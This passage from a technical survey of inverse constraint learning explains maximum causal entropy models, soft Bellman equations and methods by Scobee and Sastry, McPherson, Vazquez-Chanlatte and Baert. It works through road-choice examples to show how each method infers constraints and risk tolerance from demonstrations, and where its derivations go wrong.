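$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t, a_t) - \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, t)\Big)\Big].$$

One can solve this backwards from the last decision. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which at the last decision is just $R(s,a)$. The expert chooses the action probabilities that maximise

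$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[Q(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big],$$

subject to the condition that they add to one. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for this condition, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a \mid s)$ to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + 1\big) + \mu = 0.$$

Each probability is therefore proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, and making them add to one gives

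$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))}, \qquad V(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

Substituting this policy back in makes every square bracket equal to $V(s)$, so $V(s)$ is also the most that the expert can achieve from $s$. One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward and then leads to a random state $s'$, from which the expert can achieve $V_{t+1}(s')$. The value of the action is therefore

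$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s').$$

The choice at time $t$ is now the same problem as the last decision, but with a new $Q$, so its solution has the same form. Repeating this gives the policy at every step. The resulting equations are the soft Bellman equations, and $V$ is the soft value. As $\beta$ grows, the log-sum-exp approaches a maximum over actions, and the equations become the ordinary Bellman equations for optimal planning.

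Gleave and Toyer derive the same equations by maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching, where the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers. Their derivation also covers the expert who settles for a good enough result. In that case, the known reward is the only feature and $\beta$ is its multiplier.

Ziebart and colleagues also extended the forecaster's game in their 2010 paper. The forecaster now knows the dynamics and predicts each action as the states unfold. She minimises her worst-case expected loss by announcing the maximum causal entropy policy. Ziebart and colleagues say this guarantee doesn't hold for methods that maximise another entropy and then average over future states, which is how they describe the 2008 approach.

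### Two ways to value an action

With no discounting, the two models differ only in how they average over the next state:

$$\text{trajectory: } Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta V(s')},$$

$$\text{causal: } Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The trajectory model averages the exponentiated values and then takes the logarithm, so the best outcomes dominate. It values the pass at −0.69, while the causal model values it at −5. Both value the main road at −2. The causal model therefore predicts that the driver takes the pass with probability

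$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-2}} = 0.047.$$

For the same next-state values, the trajectory model never gives an action a lower value than the causal model does. When the possible next states have similar values, the difference is roughly $\beta/2$ times the variance of those values, so the trajectory model in effect adds a bonus for risk.

If every action has one certain outcome, each sum has a single term. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, and both models give $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s')$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities, so the exponent is $\beta$ times the sum of $Q - V$ over its steps. Each $V(s')$ cancels against the $-V(s')$ of the following step, which leaves

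$$P(\xi) = e^{\beta (R(\xi) - V(s_0))} = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\beta V(s_0)}.$$

This is the original MaxEnt formula, so the likelihoods and the greedy search from the deterministic case remain valid under causal entropy. When outcomes are random, the terms no longer cancel, because $Q$ contains the average value of the states the expert might have reached instead of the value of the state she reached.

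### Caution that looks like a constraint

Suppose an observer records many trips in which the driver never takes the pass. With only one decision per trip, forbidding the pass still raises the log-likelihood by $-\log(1 - m)$ nats per demonstration, where $m$ is the predicted probability of taking it. The table also includes the driver who can foresee the weather, and a driver who follows a realistic policy but maximises expected reward plus the entropy of whole trajectories.

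| Model of the driver | Probability of taking the pass | Gain from forbidding it (nats per trip) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory model | 0.787 | 1.55 |
| Foresees the weather | 0.441 | 0.58 |
| Maximises trajectory entropy | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Causal model | 0.047 | 0.049 |

Under the trajectory model, the observations from ten trips are about five million times more likely if the pass is closed than if it is open. Under the causal model they are only 1.6 times more likely, because a cautious driver would have avoided an open pass anyway. If each road has a 5 per cent prior chance of being closed, a closure becomes more likely than not after two trips under the trajectory model, but only after 61 under the causal model. The closure would meet Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 nats under the trajectory model but not under the causal one.

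The trajectory model can also miss a real constraint. Suppose the main road is closed and the driver always takes the pass. Adding the closure to the causal model raises the log-likelihood by 3.05 nats per trip, because without the closure that model gives a low probability to risking the snow on the pass. Adding it to the trajectory model raises the log-likelihood by only 0.24 nats per trip, because that model already gives the pass a high probability.

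These errors matter more than they would in reward learning, because the reward is fixed and only the constraints can change to absorb them.

The causal model doesn't fully solve the problem, because it assumes the expert cares only about average reward. Suppose snow reduced the reward by only 4 units, so that both roads averaged −2. The causal model would predict that the driver takes each road half the time. If she dislikes uncertainty and always takes the main road, each trip adds 0.69 nats of evidence that the other road is closed, even though it is open.

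The case for the causal model also rests more on the mathematics than on direct tests. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the model in a helicopter simulator with random dynamics, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 time steps long. A controller based on the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations. A rival method, which looks for costs that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, did poorly. The comparison didn't include the trajectory model, so it doesn't show how much of the success was due to causal entropy.

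### When the trajectory model is accurate enough

For their 2008 approximation, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and leaves the partition function nearly constant. Scobee and Sastry accept the same condition for constraint inference. They say that if it holds, the constraints found with the deterministic formula will also be approximately the best ones for the stochastic problem.

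The condition is reasonable for small delays. If the pass yielded −2.9 or −3.1 with equal chance, the trajectory model would give the driver a 0.270 probability of taking it, and the causal model would give 0.269. Even large random effects can be harmless if they are the same for every action. A storm that delays all traffic equally adds the same bonus to every road, and the bonuses cancel in the choice probabilities.

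Small effects can still add up. A route with 100 independent delays of this size receives a total bonus of about 0.5, which makes it 1.6 times as likely as a route without delays. The approximation is least suitable when an action risks a rare disaster, such as a collision, because the trajectory model gives the disaster almost no weight. People often most want to infer safety constraints in these situations.

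The Pittsburgh taxi study doesn't test the approximation, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as deterministic.

### Treating failed runs as unrecorded

Randomness also makes a hard constraint more difficult to define, because an otherwise sensible action may lead to a forbidden state by chance. Scobee and Sastry deal with this in an appendix by assuming that whoever collected the demonstrations left out every run that ended in an empty state, where no legal action remains.

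Let $p(s,a)$ be the probability that an action leads to an empty state. Since those outcomes never appear in the records, they set their probability to zero and rescale the others:

$$P^C(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{1 - p(s,a)} \quad \text{for every non-empty } s'.$$

Risky actions also appear less often in the records than in reality, because some of the runs that used them are missing. If $\pi$ is the expert's actual policy, the apparent policy is

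$$\pi^C(a \mid s,t) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s,t)\,\big(1 - p(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s,t)\,\big(1 - p(s,a')\big)}.$$

Suppose that a driver takes the main road on 50 of 100 trips and an icy road on the other 50, and that half of the icy trips end in a ditch and go unrecorded. The records then contain 50 trips on the main road and 25 on the icy one, so the icy road appears to be safe and to account for a third of her trips. Scobee and Sastry stress that these adjusted probabilities describe the records and not the environment. A planner that used them as the real dynamics would send cars down the icy road, and half of them would end in a ditch. In a deterministic MDP, the adjustment only removes the actions that lead to empty states, as before.

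Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on how people collected the data. It suits training videos from which someone has cut the accidents, but not a complete log from a car's computer, where the absence of accidents is evidence about how the driver behaves. If the records were filtered, an inferred ban on the ditch may result only from the filtering, as with the taxi firm that recorded only long trips.

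The formula for the apparent policy also accounts for only the next step. Suppose a driver is equally likely to take either of two roads. One is safe throughout, and the other leads safely to a valley where half the trips end in a flood. If an editor deletes the flooded trips from the records, two thirds of the remaining trips will use the safe road. The formula still predicts an even split at the first junction, because neither road leads directly to an empty state. Correcting this would require the probability of surviving the rest of the trip.

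Most importantly, the adjustment loses information about risk. Every recorded action appears to have no chance of failure, so an observer can't use the failure rate to tell how much danger the expert was willing to accept. Scobee and Sastry also give no rule for how the danger should affect the expert's actual policy $\pi$. They say that a full treatment of random outcomes would require causal entropy, which McPherson and colleagues later used to model risk tolerance directly.

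## Constraints and risk tolerance under causal entropy

McPherson and colleagues adapted Scobee and Sastry's greedy search to actions with random outcomes by replacing the maximum entropy trajectory model with the maximum causal entropy model. They also had to redefine state constraints, because an agent doesn't fully control which states it reaches when outcomes are random.

### Why a ban on a state stops working

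In McPherson and colleagues' test grid, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in each of the seven other directions with probability 0.1/7, or about 1.4 per cent. An agent beside a dangerous cell may therefore land in it whatever move it makes, so an outright ban on the cell makes every move from the neighbouring cells illegal. If the agent must also avoid these dead ends with certainty, the ban extends to their neighbours in turn, until hardly any legal moves remain on the grid.

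The evidence is also harder to use on a slippery grid, because the agent may have entered a cell by accident. One recorded visit therefore doesn't prove that the cell is allowed, as it would under a hard constraint without slipping.

A chance constraint sets a limit $\psi(x)$ on the risk of entering a dangerous state $x$. This solves both problems because whether an action is allowed depends on its risk, not its outcome. With $\psi(x) = 0.25$, the expert may walk past the cell (a 1.4 per cent risk) but not straight at it (a 90 per cent risk). An expert who slips into the cell while walking past has not broken the constraint. Constraints on actions remain simple bans, because the expert always controls which action to take.

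Once the thresholds are fixed, a chance constraint is still a list of forbidden state-action pairs, those too likely to lead to $x$. The soft Bellman equations therefore stay the same, except that the sum over actions leaves out these pairs.

### The ratio F

Let $C$ be the current constraint set and $C^+$ the same set with one candidate added. McPherson and colleagues score the candidate by the ratio of the exponentiated soft values with and without it:

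$$F_t(s) = \frac{e^{\beta V_t^{C^+}(s)}}{e^{\beta V_t^{C}(s)}}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the candidate makes no difference from $s$ onwards and approaches 0 as the candidate removes more of what the expert could have achieved. In a deterministic MDP, $F_0(s_0)$ is $Z(C^+)/Z(C)$, which equals one minus the eliminated mass.

An observer can compute $F$ without solving a new planning problem for each candidate. The candidate changes the value of an action only through the values of the states that may follow it. With no discounting,

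$$Q_t^{C^+}(s,a) = Q_t^{C}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \log F_{t+1}(s').$$

To get $e^{\beta V_t^{C^+}(s)}$, one exponentiates $\beta$ times this and sums over the actions that $C^+$ permits. Dividing by $e^{\beta V_t^{C}(s)}$ turns each $e^{\beta Q_t^C(s,a)}$ into the current policy's probability $\pi_C(a \mid s,t)$, which leaves

$$F_t(s) = \sum_{a} \Phi(s,a)\, \pi_C(a \mid s,t)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \log F_{t+1}(s')\Big), \qquad F_T(s) = 1.$$

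Here $\Phi(s,a)$ is 1 if $C^+$ permits the action and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose a driver can take a valley road with a reward of −3 or a mountain pass. Half the time the pass is clear and its reward is −2. Otherwise there is snow, and she chooses between a tunnel, with a total reward of −2, and a long detour, with a total reward of −10. With $\beta = 1$ and everything open, she takes the pass on 73.1 per cent of trips. The candidate constraint is that the tunnel is closed. In the snow, $F$ is about $e^{-8}$, or 0.0003, because only the detour is left. On a clear day it is 1. The exponential in the formula is the geometric mean of these two values, so for the pass it is $\sqrt{1 \times 0.0003} = 0.018$. At the start, $F_0 = 0.269 \times 1 + 0.731 \times 0.018 = 0.282$.

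Using an ordinary mean instead of the geometric one would give 0.63, the probability that a driver unaware of the closure never tries to use the tunnel. $F$ is much lower because a driver who knows about the closure would plan around it and usually avoid the pass.

The search runs one backward pass, which updates the current policy's values and the ratios for all candidates together. It still adds one constraint at a time, choosing the candidate with the smallest $F_0(s_0)$, but no longer needs Scobee and Sastry's forward pass. McPherson and colleagues give the complexity as order $|S|^2(|S|+|A|)$, where $|S|+|A|$ is the number of candidates, and say that the deterministic method has the same complexity. But the loops in their pseudocode also run over every action and every time step, so a complete pass takes $T|A|$ times as many operations.

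### Setting the threshold

The observer must also choose $\psi(x)$ for each candidate state. Lowering the threshold can only remove actions, so it can only lower the soft value and hence $F$. McPherson and colleagues therefore use the lowest threshold that is consistent with the demonstrations:

$$\psi(x) = \max\Big\{\max_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} P(x \mid s,a),\;\; \max_{s}\, \min_{a} P(x \mid s,a)\Big\}.$$

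The first term is the greatest risk of entering $x$ that the expert accepted at any recorded step. The second ensures that every state $s$ from which $x$ is one step away keeps at least one legal action.

Suppose a driver can take an icy bend at three speeds, with a 1, 4 or 20 per cent chance of landing in a ditch, and the records show her using only the two lower speeds. The first term is then 4 per cent. If even the lowest speed at another bend carries a 6 per cent risk, the second term raises the threshold to 6 per cent, although the records never show her accepting that much risk. Scobee and Sastry's rule for dead ends would instead have forbidden the second bend.

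The result is better understood as a lower limit on the driver's risk tolerance than as an estimate of it. At the first bend, every threshold from 4 per cent to just under 20 per cent permits the same two speeds, so all of them explain her driving equally well. The rule selects the lowest. The rule is also sensitive to mistakes, because it takes a maximum over all recorded steps. One careless decision in a thousand raises the threshold permanently, although an unlucky outcome after a careful decision doesn't.

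### Does the smallest F give the highest likelihood?

McPherson and colleagues claim that the candidate with the smallest $F_0(s_0)$ "will have the highest likelihood for all the demonstrations". They write the probability of a sequence of actions as the exponential of its expected reward, divided by $e^{V_0(s_0)}$ (they fold $\beta$ into the reward). A constraint would then change only the denominator. The formula is correct for a deterministic MDP, but when outcomes are random, multiplying the policy's probabilities doesn't give that formula.

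The paper doesn't calculate the exact gain in likelihood, but it follows from the paper's own soft Bellman equations. The transition probabilities are the same under $C$ and $C^+$, so only the action probabilities matter. Since $\log \pi = \beta(Q - V)$, adding the candidate changes the log-probability of one permitted action by

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a_t) \log F_{t+1}(s') - \log F_t(s_t).$$

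Summing over the steps of a demonstration and regrouping gives a total gain of

$$-\log F_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a_t) \log F_{t+1}(s') - \log F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

Each term in the large brackets is the expected value of $\log F$ at the next state minus its realised value. If every action has one certain outcome, the two values are equal and the terms are zero. Otherwise the terms average to zero, whatever policy the expert follows, because the environment draws each next state from $P$. The score $-\log F_0(s_0)$ is therefore the expected gain per demonstration, provided the demonstrations obey the candidate constraint. The ranking will be right with enough demonstrations, but chance can reverse it when there are only a few.

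The example of the driver and the tunnel illustrates this. The table gives the gain from one trip for two candidate constraints, a closed tunnel and a closed valley road.

| Recorded trip | Gain if the tunnel is closed (nats) | Gain if the valley road is closed (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 1.26 | ruled out |
| Pass, clear | −2.74 | 0.31 |
| Pass, snow, detour | 5.26 | 0.31 |
| Pass, snow, tunnel | ruled out | 0.31 |
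| Score $-\log F_0(s_0)$ | 1.26 | 0.31 |

If the only record is a trip over a clear pass, either the tunnel or the valley road could be closed. An observer using the score would infer that the tunnel is closed. But the trip is 15 times less likely if the tunnel is closed, because few drivers would risk the pass without it, so a closed valley road is the better explanation. If the valley road is closed and the tunnel open, the observer will make this mistake until the first recorded trip in snow, when the driver will almost certainly use the tunnel. The chance of having seen no snow is 50 per cent after one trip and 3 per cent after five.

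In a stochastic MDP, unlike a deterministic one, a constraint that no demonstration breaks can lower the likelihood of the demonstrations, because taking a risk is evidence that its possible consequences are tolerable. For the same reason, the lowest threshold the demonstrations allow is not always the one that makes them most likely.

The correction takes little extra computation because the backward pass has already computed $F$ for every state and time. The observer looks up the values along each recorded trip and adds the missing terms. Scobee and Sastry's guarantee for the greedy search is harder to recover, although McPherson and colleagues carry it over. Its proof relies on the share of trajectories that a constraint eliminates, and $1 - F$ does not measure that share when outcomes are random. For the tunnel, $1 - F$ is 0.72, but only 37 per cent of trips would have used it.

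### The test on a slippery grid

McPherson and colleagues tested the search on 100 simulated demonstrations. The agent minimised distance on a grid with eight directions of movement and chose its actions from the same causal entropy model that the search assumes. All true and candidate constraints on states had a threshold of 0.25.

The first three additions raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth addition was also a true constraint, but the sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. The search did not detect the true constraints outside that area. According to the paper's text, the search had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step, but the figure's caption limits this claim to the area the agent visited. The paper doesn't test a stopping rule, but the falling gains suggest stopping at about the right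 point.

The experiment shows that the search can find forbidden cells despite the slips, but it barely tests the estimation of risk tolerance. The search was given the true threshold, and on most of this grid a move enters a given neighbouring cell with probability 0.9 or 0.014, so every threshold between those values forbids the same moves. A proper test would need actions with many levels of risk and experts with different tolerances. The error in the score should also have mostly averaged out over the 100 demonstrations.

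### Rules that depend on the past

A set of forbidden state-action pairs can't express a rule such as "do not recharge while wet", because whether the robot may enter the charging cell depends on where it has been. Adding a wet-or-dry flag to the state would solve this, but an observer would have to suspect the rule to know which flag to add. The observer could instead record the whole history, but then the number of states grows exponentially. With four moves and a possible slip at each step, there are about a billion histories of ten steps.

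Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, treat such a rule as a specification, meaning the set of trajectories that count as successful. The only reward is for satisfying the specification. Let $p$ be the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, and $q$ the share of runs that would satisfy it if the agent acted at random. Under the ordinary MaxEnt model, the gain in log-likelihood over random behaviour is, per demonstration,

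$$p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If every demonstration succeeds, this reduces to $-\log q$, the familiar gain from a constraint when the nominal expert acts at random ($\beta = 0$). When random runs succeed 10 per cent of the time, the gain is 2.30 nats if every demonstration succeeds and still 1.76 nats if one in ten fails, although those failures would have ruled out a hard constraint.

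Their test resembles constraint inference, because the robot already knows that it must recharge and avoid lava and must learn only one more rule. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules from four tile colours: red for lava, blue for water, brown for drying and yellow for recharging. Among rules that the same demonstrations satisfy, the strictest always has the highest likelihood. The search could therefore skip most of the others and calculate $q$ for only 172 candidates. From five demonstrations, it recovered exactly the rule against recharging while wet. As with constraint sets, the preference for strict rules would lead to overfitting if the grammar could express any set of trajectories.

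This likelihood depends only on whether each run succeeded, so a failed run always counts against a specification that the demonstrator usually satisfies, even if every action was right and the failure was bad luck. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces it with a causal model that evaluates each action. The paper applies the soft Bellman equations to histories instead of states. A complete history has the value $\lambda$ if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is adjusted until the model succeeds as often as the demonstrator.

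To avoid listing every history, the method merges histories that have the same future. For the charging robot, two histories are equivalent if they agree on the time, the position, whether the robot is wet and whether it has already succeeded or failed. The method stores the result as a binary decision diagram, which is a compressed form of a decision tree. The diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the run, and the diagram for the full charging task had 577 nodes.

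The model was tested on six demonstrations in a grid where the robot had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping left on each move. One demonstration failed because the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time, but the observer didn't know which one.

| Specification | Log-likelihood relative to random actions |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
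| Avoid lava, do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task has the highest likelihood by 12 nats, a factor of about 160,000. Without the goal, the two safety rules explain the behaviour worse than random actions do, and they help only when combined with it. Constraint inference avoids this difficulty by assuming the observer already knows the reward.

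Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also compared the two models on a single failed run, in which wind pushed the agent off course. Under the causal model, the true specification was more than three times as likely as each of the alternatives. Under the earlier model, it was the least likely of the three specifications tested, and all three were less likely than random behaviour. These examples are small, but they directly test whether causal entropy improves the inference.

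### Searching for temporal rules

The 2019 method scores specifications but doesn't provide a way to choose which ones to try. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the causal model to guide the search. For example, the current hypothesis might be "avoid lava and recharge", but the agent makes a detour to a drying tile after falling into water. Under that hypothesis, the model predicts that the agent would probably go straight to the charger, so the method provisionally labels the direct route a failure. It then looks for a small automaton, a machine with a few memory states, that agrees with all the labels so far. To discourage overfitting, the final score adds the automaton's size to the improbability of the demonstrations.

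The method also accounts for risks that the agent accepts. If an action could have led to a bad outcome but didn't, the method gives more weight to hypotheses under which that outcome is less harmful. Given the lava and recharging rules and a single unfinished demonstration, the search found a probable automaton within six attempts. This automaton included the rule that the agent must dry off after entering water and before recharging, though other parts differed from the true automaton.

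Other researchers describe history-dependent goals with reward machines, automata that track the relevant past and determine the reward at each step. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) models the expert as an entropy-maximising agent whose state combines its position in the environment with the machine's memory. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that several machines can lead to the same behaviour, and defines a minimal machine as one with the fewest memory states among them.

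*ILCL* returns to the setting with a known reward and an unknown constraint, but does not use an entropy-based likelihood. A genetic algorithm proposes formulas in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "until". The algorithm favours formulas that every demonstration satisfies and that earlier learned policies often break. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximise reward under the chosen formula, and the two steps alternate.

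In one navigation task, the agent must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue ones until it reaches a green one. From 20 demonstrations, *ILCL* learned a formula with nearly the right distances, such as 0.205 instead of 0.2 for red. When the researchers transferred learned constraints to new environments, the other methods broke the true rule in more than 85 per cent of runs, with one exception. One of these methods, Anwar and colleagues' network, scores each step separately and so can't represent "until". *ILCL* had the lowest violation rates, but it still broke the rule in 63 per cent of runs when fitting a peg into a tilted hole, mostly by small amounts. The researchers attribute this partly to policy training, which turns the learned rule into a penalty that a high enough reward can outweigh.

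## Learned costs under causal entropy

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) learn a cost for every step, using a model of the expert that maximises causal entropy. They aimed to remove the limits of two earlier methods. McPherson and colleagues' search handles random outcomes, but only for a finite list of candidate constraints. Anwar and colleagues' network handles continuous states, but its likelihood is valid only when every action has one possible outcome.

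### Limiting the policy's cost features

The method starts from features $\phi_k(s,a) \ge 0$ that a constraint might concern, such as driving in a bus lane. A trajectory's total for a feature is $\phi_k(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi_k(s_t,a_t)$. The policy should collect as much reward and causal entropy as it can without showing more of any feature than the expert does:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R(\xi) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} H(\xi)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_k(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi_k(\xi)] \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every } k.$$

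Here the average of $H(\xi) = -\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the causal entropy, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the demonstrations, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. If an unconstrained driver would use bus lanes on a third of trips and the expert never does, the limit pushes the policy away from using them.

A multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ puts a price on each feature, which gives the Lagrangian

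$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R(\xi) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} H(\xi)\Big] - \sum_k \lambda_k \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_k(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi_k(\xi)] - \epsilon\Big).$$

The policy maximises $L$ and the multipliers minimise it. With the multipliers fixed, the soft Bellman equations give the best policy, once the cost $\lambda \cdot \phi(s,a)$ comes off the reward:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

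With no discounting and $\epsilon = 0$, the multipliers that minimise $L$ are the penalties that make the demonstrations most probable under the causal model, provided there are enough demonstrations for chance variation to average out.

### The direction of the inequality

The published formulas disagree about which way the limit points. Suppose that 1 per cent of recorded trips use a bus lane and that $\epsilon$ is 0.5 percentage points. The limit above would allow the policy to use bus lanes on up to 1.5 per cent of trips. The published versions give three other answers:

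- The preprint's inequality is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] \le \epsilon$, which requires the policy to use bus lanes on at least 0.5 per cent of trips and sets no upper limit.
- The journal version of 2025 takes the absolute value of the difference, which keeps the policy between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.
- The Lagrangian in both versions has $+\epsilon$ where the one above has $-\epsilon$, so the policy must stay at or below 0.5 per cent.

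The algorithm follows the Lagrangian, but the error doesn't affect the experiments because they all use $\epsilon = 0$. In the journal version, Baert and colleagues suggest raising the tolerance in future work to allow for imperfect experts. With their Lagrangian, this would make the limit stricter, and the penalties would keep growing even when the policy already matched the expert.

### Updating the policy and the costs

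Training alternates between the policy and the multipliers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, which improves a policy in small steps from simulated runs, trains the policy under the current costs. Each multiplier then changes in proportion to the policy's excess over the expert, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_k(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi_k(\xi)] - \epsilon\Big)\Big\}.$$

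In the three-road example, every recorded trip takes the middle road. With $\beta = 1$ and one feature per road, the first update penalises the two unused roads in the same proportions as the gradient of Anwar and colleagues' network. The policy uses the middle road less than the expert does, so the middle road's multiplier stays at zero instead of becoming a bonus. Further updates again drive the policy off both unused roads. Baert and colleagues say that the entropy term guards against overfitting, but here it doesn't stop the method from penalising a long road that may be open.

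In complex problems the right features are hard to list by hand, so Baert and colleagues let a neural network produce them. The network has up to 64 outputs, each between 0 and 1. Training lowers the outputs on steps the expert takes and raises them on steps the policy takes, in proportion to the multipliers. Before this training, the network learns to compress state-action pairs from the expert and from an unconstrained policy so that a second network can reconstruct them. This gives the features some relation to the state before they act as costs.

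Baert and colleagues prove convergence only for the tabular case, with finite states and actions and fixed features. First, they show that for fixed multipliers, repeatedly evaluating and improving the policy leads to the optimal soft policy. Second, with the best policy at each $\lambda$, $L$ is convex in $\lambda$ because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$. Their proof calls this maximum concave, but correctly concludes that the problem is convex. Third, they use a standard theorem on stochastic approximation to show that alternating between policy and multiplier updates converges to a local optimum if the policy adapts much faster than the multipliers.

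The proof doesn't cover the learned features, whose training problem isn't convex. It also doesn't show that the learned cost matches the true constraint. In the case of most interest, where the expert never breaks the constraint, the best multiplier is infinite, which leaves a gap in the proof.

### From a penalty to a ban

The three-road example shows why. Suppose only the short road has a feature, and no recorded trip takes that road. For each penalty, the table shows how often the policy takes the short road and the gain in log-likelihood for a recorded trip on the middle road.

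| Penalty on the short road | Trips on the short road | Gain per recorded trip (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 21.2% | 0.856 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 1.081 |
| 10 | 0.009% | 1.094 |
| Infinite (a ban) | 0% | 1.094 |

At any finite penalty, the policy still uses the short road occasionally, so its excess over the expert stays positive and the multiplier keeps rising, though more slowly as the excess shrinks. With a step size of 1, the excess takes roughly 100 updates to fall below 1 per cent and roughly 1,000 to fall below 0.1 per cent. Training therefore always stops at a finite penalty, and the ban is the limit as the penalty grows. The gain at that limit is exactly the 1.094 nats that forbidding the road gives.

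As in the earlier example of a short and a long route, the demonstrations provide little evidence about the size of the penalty. It would take more than 200 demonstrated trips to make a penalty of 10 twenty times as likely as a penalty of 5. But in a new task where the same road saves 10 km, the agent uses the closed road on 99 per cent of trips if the penalty is 5, and on half of them if it is 10.

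A higher $\beta$ makes the problem worse. Baert and colleagues use an entropy weight $1/\beta$ of 0.0001 in most experiments, or a $\beta$ of 10,000. At that value, a penalty of 1.0014 is enough to keep all but one trip in a million off the short road. The penalty only slightly exceeds the 1 km the road saves, so a slightly better shortcut would outweigh it.

If the expert sometimes enters a forbidden state by accident, the multiplier can settle at a finite value. If 1 per cent of recorded trips used the short road, the penalty would be 5.28 at $\beta = 1$. Baert and colleagues describe $\epsilon = 0$ as a hard constraint, but when actions have random outcomes, it only prevents the policy from violating the constraint more often than the expert did. McPherson and colleagues' limit on the risk of each action would distinguish a driver who skids into a bus lane from one who chooses to use it,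 but the feature totals don't.

### Tests on a grid, robots and a motorway

In the grid experiment, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden cells, and lost 1 point per step. To vary the randomness, Baert and colleagues raised the probability from 0 to 0.5 that the agent would move to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its chosen action. The expert supplied 50 trajectories, and each method ran with five random seeds.

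In the curves Baert and colleagues report, their method lost a little reward and committed slightly more violations as randomness increased, while Anwar and colleagues' method and Liu and colleagues' variational method got worse more quickly. An adversarial method earned the most reward at every level of randomness but broke the constraints most often. The sampling approach of Chou and colleagues recovered the true constraints perfectly when there was no randomness but otherwise became unreliable. Lowering its reward threshold let it sample less efficient trajectories too, which reduced violations but required more computation.

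The robot tests used the five tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, in which a constraint blocks the direction where reward is easiest to earn. Baert and colleagues' method earned more reward with fewer violations than the other methods on Half-Cheetah, Walker and Pendulum. On Ant the results were similar. On Swimmer their method had the fewest violations, but the adversarial method earned more reward. The next table gives the average reward of Baert and colleagues' method over ten seeds and, in brackets, the share of time steps that violated the constraint.

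| Task | $1/\beta = 0.00001$ | $1/\beta = 0.0001$ | $1/\beta = 0.001$ | $1/\beta = 0.01$ | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,985 (0%) | 7,338 (0%) | 6,057 (0%) | 6,228 (0%) | 7,131 (0%) |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,895 (0%) | 4,085 (0%) | 3,499 (0.2%) | 2,377 (2.4%) | 3,609 (0%) |
| Swimmer | 177 (33%) | 257 (0.2%) | 253 (12%) | 192 (11%) | 165 (22%) |
| Walker | 1,647 (0%) | 1,858 (0%) | 1,746 (0%) | 1,732 (0%) | 1,656 (0%) |
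| Pendulum | 27 (22%) | 26 (11%) | 32 (12%) | 29 (17%) | 21 (23%) |

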